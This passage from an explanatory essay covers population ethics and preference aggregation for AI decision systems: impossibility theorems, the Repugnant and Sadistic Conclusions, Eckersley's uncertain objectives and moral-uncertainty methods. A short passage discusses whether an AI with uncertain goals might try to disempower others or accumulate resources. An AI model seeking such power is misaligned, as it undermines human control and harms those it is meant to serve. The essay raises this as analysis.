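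*Bringing AI participation down to scale* criticises earlier projects that responded to an OpenAI call for ways to collect public input. Most of them aimed to produce general principles, which don't show when a model is following them or what it should do when they conflict. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, whose article is the subject of MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), go further. They argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions all fail to justify a model's answers, or make them politically legitimate, on questions where reasonable people disagree. Consulting a thousand people gives a company better information than a few employees have, but it doesn't give the company a mandate to settle moral disputes for everyone else.

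### Choosing a method

A designer can choose between these methods by asking whether a decision affects other people, whether it can be split, and whether there is time to deliberate.

| Decision | Affects others? | Can be split? | Time to deliberate? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of Ada's walls | No | – | – | Ada chooses |
| Use of the spare room | Yes | Yes | Yes | Share out the week |
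| Burst pipe at night | Yes | No | No | Follow a rule agreed in advance |
| Building fund | Yes | No | Yes | Deliberate, then use an agreed rule if necessary |

Deliberation can take much longer than a designer expects. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes how the United States changed its system for allocating donated kidneys after patients and others complained that it was unfair. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years. It also ended in an aggregation rule, a formula that weighs ten variables.

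The building fund affects all three residents and pays for only one project. A lottery would divide the chances among the projects, but still only one would get built. Since a lift lasts for decades, a few weeks of discussion would be a short delay. Ben might come to support the lift, giving it a majority, if he learned where its motor will really sit or put Ada's access before his own enjoyment. Or Cleo might accept the lift this year in return for a garden next year.

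The residents should still prepare for the discussion to fail. About three-fifths of the groups in the first cohort remained divided even after using the Habermas Machine. A statement that all three residents endorse, such as "the building should work for everyone who lives here", might not name a project. They therefore need a rule for breaking a deadlock, and should agree on it before the agent collects their preferences. Once they have seen the table, Ada will have a reason to argue for the utilitarian sum, and Ben and Cleo will have a reason to argue for majority vote.

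## Ranking outcomes with different numbers of people

Ada, Ben and Cleo can agree on a rule before the agent collects their preferences because all three already exist. But some decisions also determine who will exist. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of software that helps a health service allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money. The software has to trade off the length and quality of some people's lives against other people's fertility, even if nobody wrote that trade-off into it.

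Suppose the system can spend a budget on hip operations or on fertility treatment. A child who will be born only if the treatment is funded cannot state a preference now. If the money goes to hip operations, that child will never exist and so will never have a preference for the system to ignore. The Pareto condition gives no guidance here, because it compares how the same people fare under two options, and Harsanyi's theorem also assumes a fixed set of people. Counting only people alive today is not neutral. Eckersley warns that a system that learns its goal by pooling their preferences may already have a disputed answer built into it about how much future people matter.

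Rules that always agree for a fixed group can also disagree when the number of people differs between options. Among the three residents, the lift has the highest total, 150, and therefore the highest average, 50. But if one option leads to three people and another to five, the option with the highest total may not have the highest average.

Population ethics, the field that studies these comparisons, usually works with *lifetime welfare*, which is how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. A neutral life has a welfare of zero, a life worth living is above zero, and a miserable life is below zero. For now, we assume that welfare can be compared between people.

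### Total and average welfare

The *total view* ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare. It ranks 10,000 people with a welfare of 1 each above 100 people with a welfare of 80 each, because the totals are 10,000 and 8,000. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit described the general problem. For any population of at least ten billion people who all have excellent lives, the total view implies that some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit named this the *Repugnant Conclusion*.

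The *average view* divides the total by the number of people. It gives the two populations 80 and 1, so it prefers the smaller one. But its verdict on creating someone depends on how well off everyone else is. Start with the 100 people at 80:

- Adding one person at −10 gives an average of 7,990 / 101 = 79.1.
- Adding ten people at 50 gives an average of 8,500 / 110 = 77.3.

The average view therefore ranks creating one miserable person above creating ten people with good lives. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius gave the name *Sadistic Conclusion* to the claim that adding a few miserable lives can be better than adding many lives worth living. Worse, if everyone's welfare is −50, adding people at −40 raises the average, so the view counts the extra misery as an improvement.

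*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) describes *variable-value* views, a compromise that multiplies the average by a number that rises with the size of the population but levels off. If that number is n / (n + 1,000) for n people, then 100 people at 80 score 7.3, and people at 1 never score more than 1, however many there are. In a very large population, however, adding someone hardly changes the multiplier, so the view behaves like the average view and can also imply the Sadistic Conclusion.

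### Critical levels

A *critical-level* view keeps the sum but subtracts a fixed amount c, the critical level, from each person's welfare:

value = (U₁ − c) + (U₂ − c) + … + (Uₙ − c)

where each U is one person's lifetime welfare. A new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds c. With a critical level of 5, the 100 people at 80 score 100 × 75 = 7,500. The 10,000 people at 1 score 10,000 × (−4) = −40,000, so the ranking reverses.

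The drawback is that lives between 0 and 5 lower the score even though they are good for the people who live them. Adding one person at −10 changes the score by −15, while adding ten people at 3 changes it by −20. The critical-level view therefore also implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto, 2022) shows that choosing a different level does not solve the problem. If c is 5, people at 6 score 1 each, so 7,501 of them outrank the 100 people at 80. This is a milder Repugnant Conclusion, since a life at 6 is still poor. If c is 50, no number of people at 6 can outrank the 100 people at 80. But a single person at 50 then scores 0 and outranks a million people at 49, who score −1,000,000 in total although their lives are almost equally good.

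### Person-affecting views and the asymmetry

*Person-affecting* views start from the idea that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On this view, nobody loses anything if a happy person is never born. The philosopher Jan Narveson's well-known slogan is that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

Few people are neutral about making miserable people. Most who hold such a view therefore add an *asymmetry*: the misery of a possible child is a reason not to create that child, but the happiness of a possible child is no reason to do so. The table shows how the main views score additions to the 100 people at 80, if the additions don't affect those people:

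| View | Add one at −10 | Add ten at 3 | Add ten at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −10 | +30 | +500 |
| Average | −0.9 | −7.0 | −2.7 |
| Critical level of 5 | −15 | −20 | +450 |
| Person-affecting, with the asymmetry | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The last row probably matches how many people think about having children, and it avoids the Sadistic Conclusion in this example. But the asymmetry lets one miserable life outweigh any number of happy ones. Suppose that in a future generation of 1,000 people, 999 are at 80 and one is at −10. If the happy lives count for nothing, the generation scores −10, and it would be better if none of them were born. The same would be true of any real generation, since each will include some miserable lives. A defender can let happy lives offset miserable ones without otherwise counting in favour of creating people, but must then explain why happiness counts only when there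 is misery to offset.

Person-affecting views also struggle when a choice changes who is born, which Parfit called the *non-identity problem*. Suppose one policy leads to 100 people at welfare level 40 and another leads to 100 different people at 80. The first policy seems clearly worse, yet it makes nobody worse off, because the people at 40 would never have existed under the second. For the same reason, a person-affecting view doesn't always avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, point out that such a view may give no reason to prefer a small, well-off population to a much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living, if the two populations share no members and those lives are the best that anyone in the larger one could have.

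Neutrality is also hard to state consistently. Suppose adding Dora at 50 and adding her at 60 are each exactly as good as not adding her. Then adding her at 50 must be as good as adding her at 60, even though she would be better off at 60.

### Arrhenius's theorem

These failures might mean only that nobody has found the right formula. Arrhenius proved a series of theorems which show that no formula can satisfy certain sets of plausible conditions. The simplest one, as Eckersley presents it, has four:

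- *Quality*: at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- *Inequality aversion*: take any group of well-off people. If the group of worse-off people beside them is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, at any chosen level between the two.
- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations have the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
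- *Dominance addition*: making everyone better off and also adding people with lives worth living doesn't make a population worse.

Each condition applies when other things are equal. The first rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. To see the conflict, suppose that 100 people at 80 are a population of the kind that quality describes, and compare four populations:

| Population | Members | Total | Average |
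|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 80 | 8,000 | 80 |
| B | 100 people at 81 and 10,000 at 1 | 18,100 | 1.8 |
| C | 10,100 people at 2 | 20,200 | 2 |
| D | 10,100 people at 3 | 30,300 | 3 |

1. B is at least as good as A, by dominance addition. The original 100 people each gain a point, and everyone else has a life worth living.
2. C is at least as good as B, by inequality aversion. The 100 lose 79 points each, or 7,900 in total, while the other 10,000 gain one point each. If 10,000 people are not enough to justify such a loss, we can use a larger number, because the condition says that some number is enough.
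3. D is better than C, by egalitarian dominance.
4. D is therefore better than A. But quality says that A is at least as good as D.

The steps work for any size of A, so replacing 100 people with ten billion doesn't help. Thomas gives a three-line proof of this kind in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* and traces the first four theorems in the series to Arrhenius's doctoral thesis (2000).

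Every view so far, except for person-affecting views, avoids the cycle by rejecting at least one of the principles that produce it. The total view rejects quality. The average view and the critical-level view reject dominance addition, since B's average is 1.8 and its score with a critical level of 5 is −32,400. A person-affecting view can accept all four comparisons in the example, which reproduces the cycle. B is better than A because the original people gain. C is better than B because the same people exist in both and their gains exceed their losses. D is better than C because everyone gains. But A is better than D, because the original people are each 77 points worse off in D and the new people's happiness doesn't count.

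Dominance addition looks like the easiest condition to give up, because B contains great inequality that A does not. However, Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, proves another theorem without it. The argument, following Thomas's version, starts with 101 people at 3 and 100 people at 80:

1. Lower one of the 101 from 3 to −1 and raise the other 100 from 3 to 80. This is at least as good, unless sparing one person slight misery matters more than giving any number of others an excellent life.
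2. Replace the person at −1 with 20,000 people at 1. This is at least as good, unless we accept the Sadistic Conclusion.
3. The population now consists of 200 people at 80 and 20,000 at 1. Put all of them at 2, which is at least as good by inequality aversion.
4. Raise everyone to 3, which is better.

The result is 20,200 people at 3. Since 101 people at 3 were already there, the argument implies that adding 20,099 more people at 3 is better than adding 100 people at 80. Anyone who rejected dominance addition to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion now faces a version of that conclusion about adding people. Someone who holds a critical-level view can still reject step 2, but must then openly accept the Sadistic Conclusion.

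Arrhenius also compares this result with Arrow's theorem. Comparing welfare between people is the usual way to avoid Arrow's conclusion, but Arrhenius's theorems already allow such comparisons, so better measurements of welfare would not remove the conflict.

Inequality aversion is an easier assumption to dispute. It implies that enough tiny gains can make up for the loss of excellent lives. Thomas explains that this is plausible if a chain of very small steps connects the best lives to the poorest, each step worth about as much as eating a gram of chocolate. Someone might deny that such a chain exists and hold that some goods, such as deep friendship, are worth more than any number of minor pleasures. No number of small gains could then make up for a fall from 81 to 2. This view avoids the contradiction, but it implies that at some point a seemingly small decline in a life matters more than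 any number of improvements to worse lives.

### A ranking that avoids both conclusions

The theorems leave some room, because a ranking can avoid the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions if it gives up something else. Sakamoto's paper, in its version of April 2024, constructs one that also treats all people alike, favours every gain that harms nobody and never objects to narrowing a gap between two people by a transfer. In its simplest form, it scores a population by

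f(total welfare) + geometric mean of everyone's welfare

The function f rises with the total but never exceeds a fixed limit. The geometric mean multiplies the n people's welfare levels and takes the nth root, and it counts as zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below. Suppose f is 10 × total / (1,000 + total) for positive totals:

| Population | f(total) | Geometric mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
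| 100 people at 80 | 8.9 | 80 | 88.9 |
| 10,000 people at 1 | 9.1 | 1 | 10.1 |
| 100 people at 80 and one at 0 | 8.9 | 0 | 8.9 |

The score for people at 1 stays below 11 however many of them there are, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Adding people with positive welfare also always scores higher than adding people with negative welfare. But the last row shows a drawback. A single neutral life, which is not bad for the person who lives it, cuts the happy population's score from 88.9 to 8.9, below that of the 10,000 people at 1. Raising the other 100 people to a million points each would not make up for this, because f can't exceed 10.

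Sakamoto acknowledges that, under this formula, one such life would ruin a "galactic utopia" of trillions of happy people, and considers that ranking unacceptable. Other formulas share this flaw. Sakamoto proves that the impossibility returns if we also require that large enough gains for everyone else can compensate for adding one neutral life, given continuity and two weak conditions about equality and progress. Continuity means, roughly, that tiny changes in welfare don't cause sudden reversals in the ranking.

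The impossibility returns in another form if we demand slightly more. Suppose the ranking must also avoid the milder Repugnant Conclusion about lives just above a critical level, and adding a better group must never be worse than adding a worse one. No ranking that meets both requirements can also be continuous, favour gains that harm nobody, respect a minimal preference for equality and have a critical level for even one population. For a designer, the result is mainly a warning that a formula may pass the two famous tests and still fail badly on a case neither covers.

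### When the average view acts like the total view

Another problem with the average view depends on who is counted in the average. The world contains people a decision doesn't affect, including everyone who has already died. It may also contain animals whose welfare matters. Tarsney and Thomas call these the *background population*. They prove that if the background population is large enough, the average view ranks options as a critical-level view would, with the critical level equal to the background population's average welfare.

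Suppose the background consists of 100,000 individuals whose average welfare is 0:

- Adding 100 people at 80 gives an average of 8,000 / 100,100 = 0.080.
- Adding 10,000 people at 1 gives an average of 10,000 / 110,000 = 0.091.

The average view now ranks the 10,000 people higher, as the total view does. Dividing by 100,100 or by 110,000 makes little difference, so the option with the larger total also has the higher average. According to Tarsney and Thomas's formula, the ranking switches once the background exceeds 39,500 people. Variable-value views behave the same way when the background is large enough, but no single formula gives the threshold for all of them.

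The actual background population is probably enormous. Tarsney and Thomas note that the Earth has had billions of mammals and trillions of vertebrates at any time in recent history. If these animals count, choosing the average view over the total view may change few decisions. A large background also weakens a common reason for caring less about human extinction. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 1. With no background, the average view ranks raising them to 2 above creating any number of new people at 1.5. With a large background whose average welfare is 0, it ranks creating enough new people at 1.5 above raising the existing people to 2.

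Someone could restrict the average to people who will live in the future, and Tarsney and Thomas acknowledge that such versions challenge their argument. But the restriction needs its own justification. Without the restriction, the average view's advice depends on facts that seem irrelevant, such as how happy the ancient Romans were. If most animals have had bad lives and the background average welfare is −5, the average view even implies that creating people with welfare of −3 is an improvement.

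### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

If every alternative has such drawbacks, the Repugnant Conclusion may be true. Its defenders argue that our intuitions about it are unreliable. Zuber and colleagues list several possible reasons. Nobody can picture the difference between ten billion people and ten trillion. We may imagine ourselves as members of each population and choose the one we would rather live in. We are bad at adding up many small amounts. When we try to imagine a life barely worth living, we may picture one that is actually bad.

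These explanations are plausible, but they don't show that the intuition is wrong, since an unreliable judgment can still be correct. A stronger argument is that the theorems derive the Repugnant Conclusion from principles that most people accept in less extreme cases. Someone who is more certain of dominance addition and inequality aversion than of quality can treat Arrhenius's cycle as a proof that D is better than A.

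Zuber and colleagues' article, published in the journal *Utilitas*, is a joint statement by 29 philosophers, economists and others. They agree on three points:

- A theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.
- The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent.
- Other properties of a theory matter too and may decide between theories.

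The signatories do not endorse the Repugnant Conclusion, the total view or any population policy, and they disagree about the reasons for their three points. Some think the Repugnant Conclusion may never matter in practice, because no real decision involves populations of unlimited size. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for the question to make sense. The signatories also report that Parfit, late in life, called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible.

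The statement leaves open whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable, and its many signatures are not an argument for its position. They do show that a designer can't rule out the total view by saying that experts agree it is absurd.

Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, defends a position close to the statement's second point. Even if our most carefully considered moral beliefs contradict each other, it doesn't follow that none of them is reliable, because an inconsistency shows only that at least one belief is false. Moberger gives the example of a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner. For each ticket, we can be almost certain that it will lose. These trillion beliefs can't all be true, yet we are still extremely reliable at identifying losing tickets.

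Those who accept the Repugnant Conclusion face a further problem, because the total view implies the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*, in which the larger population also contains many terrible lives. For example, 1,000 people at −50 and 60,000 people at 1 have a total welfare of 10,000, more than the 8,000 of 100 people at 80. Many people who can accept a huge population of modest lives will find it harder to accept that such lives could justify a thousand terrible ones. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), also by Arrhenius, bases a theorem on a condition only slightly stronger than avoiding this conclusion.

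### Giving up transitivity

All these proofs assume that "better than" is transitive. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested that it isn't. If they are right, we could say without contradiction that B is better than A, C is better than B, D is better than C, and A is better than D.

This may be tolerable for someone who only wants to describe values, but an agent has to choose. If all four populations are available, each is worse than one of the others, so an agent that may choose only an option at least as good as every alternative has no permissible choice. The residents' majority cycle over the spare room creates the same problem.

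The agent could give up ranking outcomes and use rules about what it is wrong to choose. Such rules needn't be transitive, because whether a choice is wrong can depend on what else is available. Arrhenius (2022) illustrates this in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* with an example from Parfit. A woman can have a child with a mild disability or no child, and either choice seems permissible. But if she could also have the same child without the disability, it seems wrong to have the child with the disability.

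Arrhenius then shows that the paradox returns anyway. Suppose the agent must choose between A, B, C and D, and no promises, rights or other considerations favour any of them:

1. Choosing C is wrong, because D has the same number of people and everyone in it is better off.
2. If choosing C is wrong, so is choosing B, because C has the same number of people, no inequality and a higher average.
3. If choosing B is wrong, so is choosing A, because in B the original people are better off and the others have lives worth living.
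4. If choosing A is wrong, so is choosing D, because A's members have excellent lives and D's have lives barely worth living.

Every option is now wrong, although the argument never assumed that "better than" is transitive. Arrhenius thinks an acceptable morality must always leave some permissible choice, so one of the four judgments must be rejected. Someone could instead accept that such dilemmas exist and advise people to avoid them, but that advice doesn't help an agent already in one.

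### Allowing incomparable populations

A more modest proposal is that some populations are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equally good. This avoids the contradiction about Dora, because adding her at 50 and adding her at 60 can both be incomparable with not adding her, while 60 is still better than 50.

But the neutrality then spreads to harms. Suppose adding someone anywhere between 10 and 60 is incomparable with adding nobody, and consider three options:

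- Nobody is added.
- Dora is added at 20, and nobody else is affected.
- Dora is added at 60, but existing people lose 30 points in total.

The third option is better than the second if we add up gains and losses, because Dora gains 40 points and the others lose 30. The second is not worse than adding nobody. The third can't be worse than adding nobody either, because the second, which is worse than the third, would then also be worse than adding nobody. Adding a happy person has therefore stopped a real loss to existing people from counting as a change for the worse. John Broome, who raised this objection, called this kind of neutrality greedy.

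Incomparability alone doesn't satisfy Arrhenius's conditions either. Suppose A and B are incomparable. Then B is not worse than A, as dominance addition requires. But the quality condition still requires A to be at least as good as D. Since D is better than C and C is at least as good as B, A must be better than B, which contradicts the assumption that they are incomparable. Arrhenius's 1999 theorem likewise does not assume that all populations are comparable.

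Incomparability offers a less drastic way to break a condition. Someone who doubts that C is at least as good as B can say that the two are incomparable, without claiming that B is better. Eckersley proposes building this kind of uncertainty into an AI system's objective. That seems more honest than giving a precise score on questions that divide careful people so deeply. But the health service still has to spend its budget, and it can't use the ranking to choose between hip operations and fertility treatment if their outcomes are incomparable.

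## What an AI should do when no ranking of populations is satisfactory

A health service choosing between hip operations and fertility treatment has to set its budget before philosophers agree on how to rank populations. Health services already use formulas for such choices. Britain's National Health Service, for example, counts quality-adjusted life years, the years of life a treatment is expected to add, weighted by their quality. Suppose a hip operation adds the equivalent of two good years, and a successful fertility treatment produces a child who lives for 70 years. If the child's years count, one birth is worth 35 operations. If they don't, only the benefit to the parents counts. The same question arises in long-range planning. A planning tool that counts the years of life malaria nets add, but not the years contraception prevents, is built on the assumption that the lost years of people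 who are never born don't matter.

Eckersley argues that the impossibility theorems apply to an AI system that uses such a formula as much as to the formula itself. The American system for allocating kidneys uses a formula to help decide who lives, without any language model. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested language models on healthcare allocation, from judging patients' responsibility for their behaviour to deciding who gets care, in an experiment rather than in real use. In fertility care or long-range planning, an AI system could influence who is born just by ranking the options for an official. Eckersley is particularly concerned about decision-support tools whose advice people are reluctant to question.

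### Why learning from people does not solve the problem

Eckersley considers five responses to the theorems and recommends only the last, which is to make the machine's objective uncertain.

Eckersley argues that these paradoxes matter even if today's systems make only small changes, because the same conflicts already arise in ordinary bureaucratic decisions and a chain of small decisions can have a large effect. In the previous section, for example, each step from population A to population D looked acceptable, but together the steps replaced 100 people at 80 with 10,100 people at 3.

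A more popular response is to let the machine learn its objective from human feedback instead of writing one down. The theorems still apply if training produces a score for every outcome, because the scores form a ranking and the theorems cover every ranking. The feedback may also be inconsistent, since someone who compares the populations two at a time could easily prefer B to A, C to B, D to C and A to D. No set of scores can reproduce all four preferences, so training has to override at least one of them.

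Designers could also give average and total welfare fixed weights. Suppose a population's score is its average welfare plus a hundredth of its total. Then 100 people with welfare 80 score 80 + 80 = 160, and 10,000 people with welfare 1 score only 1 + 100 = 101. But 100,000 people with welfare 1 score 1,001. Weights that seem sensible for today's population can therefore make the average almost irrelevant in a larger one.

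The remaining option is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as defenders of the total view do. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of these conclusions into a machine now, given how uncertain and divided people are about them. The argument is partly about legitimacy, since even a designer who is right to accept the total view has no mandate to impose it on a health service's patients.

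### At least two principles must stay uncertain

Eckersley proposes letting the machine treat some outcomes as incomparable. If a principle requires one outcome to be at least as good as another, but the machine treats the two as incomparable, Eckersley calls the principle *uncertainly satisfied*. The machine doesn't follow the principle, but it doesn't rank the two outcomes the opposite way either.

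Eckersley proves that at least two principles must be left uncertain, so it is impossible to leave only the most doubtful one uncertain. In the previous section's cycle, dominance addition ranks B at least as high as A, inequality aversion ranks C at least as high as B, egalitarian dominance ranks D above C, and quality ranks A at least as high as D.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose the machine fully accepts the first three and is uncertain only about quality.
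2. By transitivity, D is then better than A.
3. So A and D are not incomparable after all. The machine has ranked them in the order that quality forbids.

The same argument applies to uncertainty about any other single principle, because the remaining three always determine the comparison that was supposed to stay open. Uncertainty about two principles avoids the contradiction. For example, a machine uncertain about inequality aversion and quality can hold that B is at least as good as A and that D is better than C, without comparing A or B with C or D.

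A machine could instead give each comparison a probability, for example a 70% chance that B is better than A. Eckersley proves that if n principles form a cycle, their probabilities of being violated can't all be below 1/n, because any ranking violates at least one of them and the probabilities must therefore add up to at least 100%. With four principles, at least one must have a 25% chance or more of being violated, so a system can't consistently assign each of them a 95% chance of being satisfied.

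Neither theorem shows which principles to doubt. Both set only a minimum for how many comparisons a machine must leave open, so a machine that left every comparison open would satisfy them but be useless.

Eckersley hopes that uncertainty would also make powerful AI systems safer. He conjectures that agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. This is doubtful, because an agent that can't decide between total and average welfare may still find that controlling more resources would help it increase both.

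### What language models' answers show

There is little direct evidence about how language models rank populations. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) gave models utilitarian dilemmas about whether to help everyone impartially and whether to harm some people to help others. The models tended to strongly endorse impartial help and strongly reject such harm, a combination that matched neither the general public nor the moral theories in the comparison. The researchers discarded the results of 5 of 30 models as too inconsistent. The dilemmas didn't vary how many people would exist, so a model that endorsed impartial help could favour the total view, the average view or neither.

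A model's stated opinions may also be a poor guide to its behaviour. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* cites earlier studies in which models' moral positions differed from their later decisions.

An auditor could test a model by asking it to compare populations A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and A in separate conversations, with varied wording, and then giving it budget decisions with the same structure. If the model confidently follows all four principles, its rankings form a cycle. If it confidently follows three and treats only the fourth pair as incomparable, Eckersley's proof shows that its answers are still inconsistent.

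### Acting without a ranking

Even an incomplete ranking rules out some options. In the example, the machine should never choose C when D is available. Eckersley lists several strategies for choosing among the remaining options and acknowledges that none is ideal.

If the machine does nothing and the health service leaves the money unspent, patients remain in pain. Some people who want children also become too old for the treatment to work, so a long enough delay amounts to a decision against those births.

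The AI could ask a human supervisor to decide. This makes somebody accountable and works for a decision like an annual budget, but it is impractical for thousands of small decisions. The supervisor also faces the same conflict between principles and may simply approve whichever option the AI lists first.

An AI could choose at random, which at least avoids sacrificing the same principle every time. Over many decisions, however, random choice becomes a policy. If the AI tosses a fair coin to allocate each £10,000, about half the budget will go to each treatment, and somebody should have to defend that split.

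The AI could search for a better option, such as a cheaper hip implant that leaves enough money for both treatments. Finding one is the best result, but the search takes time and may fail. Eckersley adds that a very capable system could do research to break the tie.

Finally, it could treat incomparable options as equally good, but then any tiny advantage would decide between them. If the hip operations became £1 cheaper, the machine would have to choose them, even though saving £1 doesn't make the options any easier to compare.

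A series of acceptable choices can also lead to a worse outcome than the one originally planned. Suppose the machine plans to bring about D. It may switch to B, because the two are incomparable, and later from B to C for the same reason. It has then exchanged D for C, which is worse. To avoid this, the machine has to remember the options it has given up and refuse any option worse than one of them.

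### Weighing theories by their probability

An AI can avoid gaps in its ranking by giving each theory of population ethics a probability of being correct. For each option, it multiplies each theory's probability by the option's value under that theory, then adds up the results. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, examine this method, which they call maximising *expected moral value*.

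The method needs a common scale for the theories, just as the utilitarian sum needs one for people. In one of their examples, population A has 4 people with an average welfare of 50, and B has 16 people with an average of 25. The totals are 200 and 400. If the total and average views are equally likely, B leads by

½ × (400 − 200) + ½ × (25 − 50) = 87.5

But nothing in the average view determines the size of its units. Multiply its numbers by a million, and A wins easily.

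Whatever fixed scale the machine uses, the total view comes to dominate when populations are large enough. Suppose the machine gives the average view a 99% probability and the total view 1%, counts a point of average welfare the same as a point of total welfare, and considers adding one person at 10 to a population at 80:

| Existing people | Change in average | Change in total | Expected moral value |
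|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.69 | +10 | −0.59 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.00007 | +10 | +0.10 |

Adding one person changes average welfare less as the existing population grows, but the change in total welfare stays the same. The machine therefore follows the theory that ranks populations by total welfare, even though it assigns that theory only a 1% probability of being true.

The same thing can happen with realistic decisions. Greaves and Ord imagine that the present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. They assume that if humanity avoids this extinction, it will last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, or 70 trillion in total. If seven billion people are alive now, the sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million lives, and it saves an expected 700 million future lives. On the total view, this is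 a net gain of 693 million lives, so that view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it. A probability of just over 1% for the total view is therefore enough to decide the matter. In their example about settling 100,000 planets, a probability of 1 in 100 million is enough.

These calculations assume that both theories value a given gain to a living person equally. If the machine instead gives each theory an "equal say", for example by equalising variance, the total view dominates less easily, and the result depends on details such as which options the scale covers. Critical-level views can also change the result. A 40% probability for the total view and a 10% probability for a critical level of 50 together work like a 50% probability for a critical level of 10. Adding many people with welfare below 10 would then count against an option, and could outweigh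 every other theory.

Critics can object that the method lets a far-fetched theory decide the choice whenever the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Greaves and Ord compare this to a mugger who promises an astronomical reward for your wallet, whom you should ignore despite the tiny chance that the promise is true. They think the extinction example is more like insuring a house, since 1% is not an absurdly low probability for a theory that many experts hold. The insurance comparison seems right for modest sacrifices. But the method also leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, however low a probability the machine assigns to the total view, and Greaves and Ord accept that this may be a reason to modify the method.

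A *moral parliament* limits such takeovers. Each theory gets seats in proportion to its probability, and imaginary delegates vote on what to do. With 1% of the seats, the total view can't win merely because it assigns higher stakes to the decision. However, majority voting ignores how much is at stake under each theory, and it can produce cycles.

It helps to let delegates trade votes, so that the total view's delegates could, for example, give up their say on hospital budgets in return for precautions against extinction. But the outcome then depends on the bargaining rules. Eckersley objects that a parliament still contains a hidden exchange rate between theories and doesn't escape the impossibility theorems. A parliament is better understood as a way to share power between theories than as a way to find the right ranking.

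### Following the people now alive

Another approach is to ask what living people want instead of choosing a theory. This has democratic appeal, since only living people can vote, complain or withdraw their consent. The approach doesn't have to be selfish, because many people care about their descendants, and Greaves and Ord observe that most people already think human extinction would be very bad.

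An AI that follows only the preferences of living people is open to an objection that Eckersley, borrowing a term from economics, calls *dictatorship of the present*. Suppose a policy gives 100 living people one point of welfare each and takes ten points from each of 1,000 future people. If the living care only about themselves, the AI adopts the policy, although it lowers total welfare by 9,900 points.

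A little concern for the future would prevent this. The future loss is 10,000 points, so each living person would oppose the policy if they valued a point for a future person at slightly more than a ten-thousandth of a point for themselves. But this works only if their concern grows with the number of people affected, and people are bad at imagining large numbers.

An agent that relies on living people's preferences protects future people only to the extent that living people care about them. A designer who follows Dworkin and removes preferences about other people would remove this protection too. The agent should therefore count living people's concern for future generations, and preferably also have firm limits on the harm it may do to those generations.

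The group of people now alive also changes over time. If the machine keeps its original list, it will eventually serve only people who have died. If it updates the list, anyone who can influence who is added can influence what the machine does.

### When someone can manufacture claimants

Software can be copied in moments, whereas humans take decades to change an electorate by having children. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what would happen if digital minds had interests that matter morally and each copy counted as much as a person.

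If the residents could copy themselves, and each copy had the same preferences as the original, they could change the decision without lying. With two copies of Ben, the totals for the building fund become 170 for the lift, 225 for insulation and 240 for the roof garden, so the garden wins under the utilitarian sum. With two copies of Ada instead, the lift wins a majority vote by three to two. If both keep copying themselves, the result depends on who can afford more computers.

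Exact copies don't affect maximin's choice because they don't change either option's lowest score, but a newly designed mind can. If Ada created a mind that got 50 points from the lift and only 5 from insulation, insulation's lowest score would fall to 5, below the lift's 10, and maximin would choose the lift.

Money raises the same problem. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a basic income shared equally among people and fast-multiplying digital minds would fall below what a human needs to survive. Dividing the money by how much each recipient would benefit could be even worse for humans. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life in digital minds.

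A digital mind could also have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as wanting at least fourteen stars to exist. An agent that maximises total satisfied preferences could raise that total by filling computers with such minds instead of helping anyone who already exists.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom treat two different cases as one: a single mind that benefits more than any human could (a "utility monster"), and many ordinary minds that together outweigh humans. The distinction matters because limits on copying would stop someone from multiplying their vote but wouldn't restrain a utility monster.

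Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules we would accept if humans could duplicate themselves. A person might have to share one vote with all their copies, or deposit enough money to support each new mind before creating it. If Ben made two copies of himself and each of the three had a third of a vote, copying would give him no extra voting power.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, develops a related idea for a different question, what an AI has reason to care about. An agent adds up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how much of the agent's own identity each of them carries:

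S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

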